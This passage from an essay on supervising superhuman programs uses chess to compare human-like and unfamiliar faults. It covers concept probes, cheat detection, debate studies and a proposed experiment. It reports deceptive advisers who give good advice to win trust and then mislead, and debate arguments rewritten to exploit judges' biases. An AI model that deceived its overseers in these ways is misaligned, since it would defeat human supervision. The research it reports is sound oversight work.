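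When faults look natural, a supervisor also has less reason to trust normal-looking moves. About 0.3% of the unfamiliar program's normal-looking moves are faulty, compared with about 0.9% for the human-like program with natural-looking faults. The second rate is almost the same as the fault rate for all of that program's moves, so a supervisor would learn almost nothing from seeing that a move looks normal.

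These percentages are invented, and the real ones probably depend on whether the program copied its faults from human games.

### Similar moves, different reasons

A program can play familiar moves without having familiar reasons for them, so a supervisor who assumes those reasons may wrongly trust it in new kinds of position. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined one such program, a model built by other researchers. It has 270 million parameters and plays at a rating of about 2750 without search. The model turns a position into lists of numbers, processes them through 18 layers, and then gives each move a probability.

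The researchers wanted to know whether these numbers contain human chess concepts. They chose six, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where enemy pawns cannot easily drive a knight away. For each concept they trained probes, small separate programs that try to tell from one layer's numbers whether a position illustrates the concept. One kind of probe looks for a vector v such that

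v · r (position with the concept) > v · r (position without it)

where r stands for the layer's numbers. A vector chosen at random would get about half of such pairs right, so an accuracy of 50% means that the probe has found nothing.

The probes recognised concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50% to 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's early layers represent the board in a roughly human way, and that layers closer to the choice of move shift towards "alien representations".

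Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Memorised openings are useless there, but concepts such as knight outposts still apply. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. The best type of probe, trained on standard chess, fell from 83.6% to 72.4% accuracy on knight outposts when tested on Chess960. They summarise the overall fall as 10–20%, but their detailed results show falls of between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points, with an average of about 7.6.

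The model's own play weakens far more in Chess960, dropping from grandmaster strength to nearly amateur level. People who had watched only its standard games might have thought it had a general understanding of the centre or of outposts, because it moved like a player who does. They could not have told from those games how badly it would play when the pieces started on other squares.

The decline across layers is weaker evidence. When a probe fails, the layer may still contain the concept in a form that this simple method can't detect. The last layers also have to produce a move, so they may drop information that the model has already used. Lomasov and colleagues write that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared the layers of one model, not models of different strength. They also didn't probe a program that imitates people, such as Maia, whose late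 layers might show the same decline. Even a successful probe doesn't establish that the concept influences the move. To test that, researchers would have to alter the layer's numbers and see whether the move changed.

Probes also detect only the concepts researchers test for. Schut and colleagues, who taught grandmasters some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, point out that earlier work on AlphaZero mostly tested for concepts people already had and left out its search. A program could represent every concept tested and still rely on something else when it picks a move.

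### What cheating detection suggests

Chess websites have to tell human moves from engine moves because some players secretly consult an engine. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair play rules. Early detection methods counted how often a player chose the engine's top-ranked move. Later ones also account for the difficulty of the position and the strength of the player. According to Keren, investigators can use models like Maia as a baseline and look for systematic departures from what people of the player's rating play, or from what that particular player usually plays.

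A program that stays close to the baseline is harder to identify as a machine. That alone doesn't hurt a supervisor, who normally knows that the player is a program. But investigators' methods could help a supervisor find only faults that depart from human play, because these methods would not flag a typical human blunder.

*AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022), which proposes using engines to break ties in tournaments, argues that top players now play more like engines because they study with them. An honest grandmaster may therefore look more suspicious than one would have thirty years ago.

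In his own experiment, Keren tested how much a few moves can matter. A Stockfish weakened to a 1500 rating played an equal opponent, while a full-strength version rated 3190 occasionally chose a move for White. Each result is an average over a million games.

| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| One move, chosen at random | 51% |
| Five moves, chosen at random | 59% |
| One move, at a well-chosen moment | 71% |
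| Two moves, at well-chosen moments | 82% |

Two well-timed moves were enough to make White perform like a player about 260 points stronger than the opponent. Many detection methods need a large number of excellent moves to identify a cheat, so someone who cheats this rarely is hard to catch.

A harmful move at one of these moments could presumably lose as much as a good one gains, although Keren tested only helpful moves in games between engines. Supervisors with little time would therefore do better to examine the moments when the available moves differ most in value than the moves that look odd. But they would need a way to find those moments without relying on the program they are supervising.

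### Advice from stronger players

A few chess players have tested whether someone can use advice from stronger players when some of them are lying. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player faced a chess program with help from three advisers who were very roughly 700 rating points stronger. Zane advised honestly, while the other two tried to make the player lose. The player knew that only one adviser was honest, but not which one.

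The player won, and said afterwards that judging the suggested moves had been much easier than thinking of them. But the player also thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. The liars had mostly recommended good moves to gain trust, and the game ended before they could exploit it. Zane once recommended a queen move that was a mistake. One of the liars thought the move was good and invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, but the worry later turned out to be correct. Near the end, Zane suggested a pawn sacrifice that he believed would win easily, and the player refused because it looked suspicious.

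In a later comment on *Deception Chess*, Zane said he had organised only two games. In the second, a beginner took a rook against the honest adviser's warning and lost. Two games are too few to show how often people recognise bad advice, and the advisers were far from superhuman.

In *AI debate*, an online exercise inspired by these games, a chess player wrote the arguments of two imaginary AIs, one truthful and one deceptive. The three readers who posted their choice of move after the first debate all picked the weaker one, though the author admitted that the two moves were close in strength. One reader had at first leaned towards the truthful side, but lost confidence in it because its main line was too long to check.

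In a second debate, readers could ask questions. One reader questioned both sides at length and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive side. The move that side recommended turned an advantage of about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. The reader had never asked about the reply that refuted the move, and still couldn't see why the reply worked after following an engine's analysis for six moves.

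In both experiments, people chose bad moves that would look plausible, so these moves are a rough stand-in for faults that look human. Several judges fell for them. But neither experiment included advisers who recommended unfamiliar moves, so we can't tell whether the judges would have done better or worse with such advisers.

### Showing the rest of the game

Another way to help a supervisor is to show what would happen after a move. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) note that only someone about as strong as AlphaZero can judge a single one of its Go moves. They propose asking a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, the first copy for its answer, and so on until the game ends, when even a novice can see who has more points.

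A supervisor can test the engine's rook sacrifice from the earlier examples by having a second program defend as well as it can. If the line ends in checkmate nine moves later, the supervisor can see that the attack worked, even though they could not have found it. The sacrifice is sound only if the attacker has an answer to every defence, and this line shows only one. But the second program was choosing the best defence it could find, so its loss is evidence that the other defences would fail too.

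Irving and colleagues compare this with results in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge who only has time to check a proposed solution can settle problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes NP and perfect play in games of limited length. Irving and colleagues intend the comparison as an analogy, since real programs are not perfect debaters and people are not reliable checkers.

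Debate of this kind doesn't require human-like moves, but it does require a critic that can find the program's mistakes. Two copies of KataGo, for example, might both overlook a threatened ring of stones and play on as if it were safe, so the supervisor would see nothing wrong. An opponent trained to look for weaknesses, like the adversary that beat KataGo, would be a better critic.

The line also has to continue until the supervisor can judge the outcome. Engine lines often end in a position rated slightly better, which may mean little to a weaker player. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players to follow, especially non-experts. If the program plays the line out to checkmate, the supervisor no longer has to follow every move. But this shows only that the program can win from there, which is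 of little help if the supervisor has to take over.

### Debate in words

Most subjects have no final score, so the debaters have to argue in words. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments must determine where this holds. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as judges on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge and debaters had the same information, weaker judges did little or no better with a debate than by answering alone. A single adviser that chose which answer to defend was as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

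Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for when debate does help. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions with only the proposer's defence.

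The researchers tried five pairs of models. In three, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, judges who reached the right verdict had almost always worked through the problem themselves. In one unsuccessful pair, the share who did so was 67–82% without a critic but 16–31% with one. These judges tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that the successful pairs were also the most capable.

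In chess, a superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition, but the supervisor would have to meet the second. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. A supervisor might therefore need only one good objection, such as "a pawn recaptures on d5", as long as it is short enough to check on the board.

Human judges' biases can also be exploited. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate, written by language models, about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a human bias, for instance by making them longer or adding jargon. The changes moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to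 14.2), whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

The effect may be smaller for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten versions that had already swayed at least one of six language models. None of the four kinds of manipulation had a statistically significant effect by itself. But the study suggests that an adviser can gain trust without giving better evidence. A line of chess moves leaves less room for this, because describing the moves in jargon doesn't change which side they leave in checkmate.

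### An experiment that would test the premise

No study appears to have compared how accurately people judge human-like and unfamiliar moves by programs stronger than themselves. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Allie's opponents about their experience but didn't ask them to identify Allie's faulty moves. The debate studies varied the arguments that judges read, but not how human-like the judged behaviour was.

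A direct test could begin with single moves. Researchers would look for positions in which an engine rates two moves as equally good, but Maia-3 gives one a high probability of being played by a person and the other a very low one. They would also collect mistakes with high and low probabilities, matched by how much they worsen the player's position. Club players would then approve or reject the moves one at a time, without using an engine. Researchers would check these judgments against deeper searches by several strong engines.

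*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) offers a useful model for assigning positions to conditions. Its human study has people solve puzzles under three conditions: no guidance, guidance written by a person and guidance written by a language model. It splits 30 puzzles into three groups of ten and rotates the groups across three versions of the test, so each puzzle appears once in every condition and no condition gets only the easy ones. The same rotation would work in a study where people approve moves instead of solving puzzles.

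The researchers would need to separate better judgement from greater willingness to approve. A standard measure is

d′ = z(share of faulty moves rejected) − z(share of sound moves rejected)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. A supervisor who guesses has a d′ of zero. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

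| Result | Faulty moves rejected | Sound moves rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar moves | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Human-like moves, if people only become more trusting | 50% | 22% | 0.77 |
| Human-like moves, if people judge better | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

In the second row, supervisors reject far fewer sound moves but also let through more faulty ones, and their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. Only the third row would support the case for human-like play.

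Researchers would then have to repeat the test with whole programs, because human-like training may change which faults a program has. They would need two equally strong superhuman programs, one of which plays much more like a human. They could take faulty moves from each program's real games and add others caused by software errors they introduce on purpose. The shares of each program's faulty moves and sound moves that people find strange would replace the invented percentages in this section's opening example.

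Some participants should first practise on the unfamiliar program's moves and learn after each one whether it was sound. Others should see its moves with a line of play from a critic. If either group judged as well as the people supervising the human-like program, developers could help supervisors without restricting the program's moves.

The experiment would be fairly large but feasible. Suppose supervisors reject 60% of faulty moves in one condition and 65% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,470 judgements of faulty moves in each condition. About 75 players could provide these by judging 20 faulty moves each, but researchers would need more players if each player's judgements tended to be similar.

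Such a test would contain far more faulty moves than a supervisor would see at work. People may check every move carefully when they expect half to be bad, but may not after approving 200 sound moves in a row. A final round should therefore use long games with only one or two faulty moves, and record whether the supervisor intervenes before they do damage.
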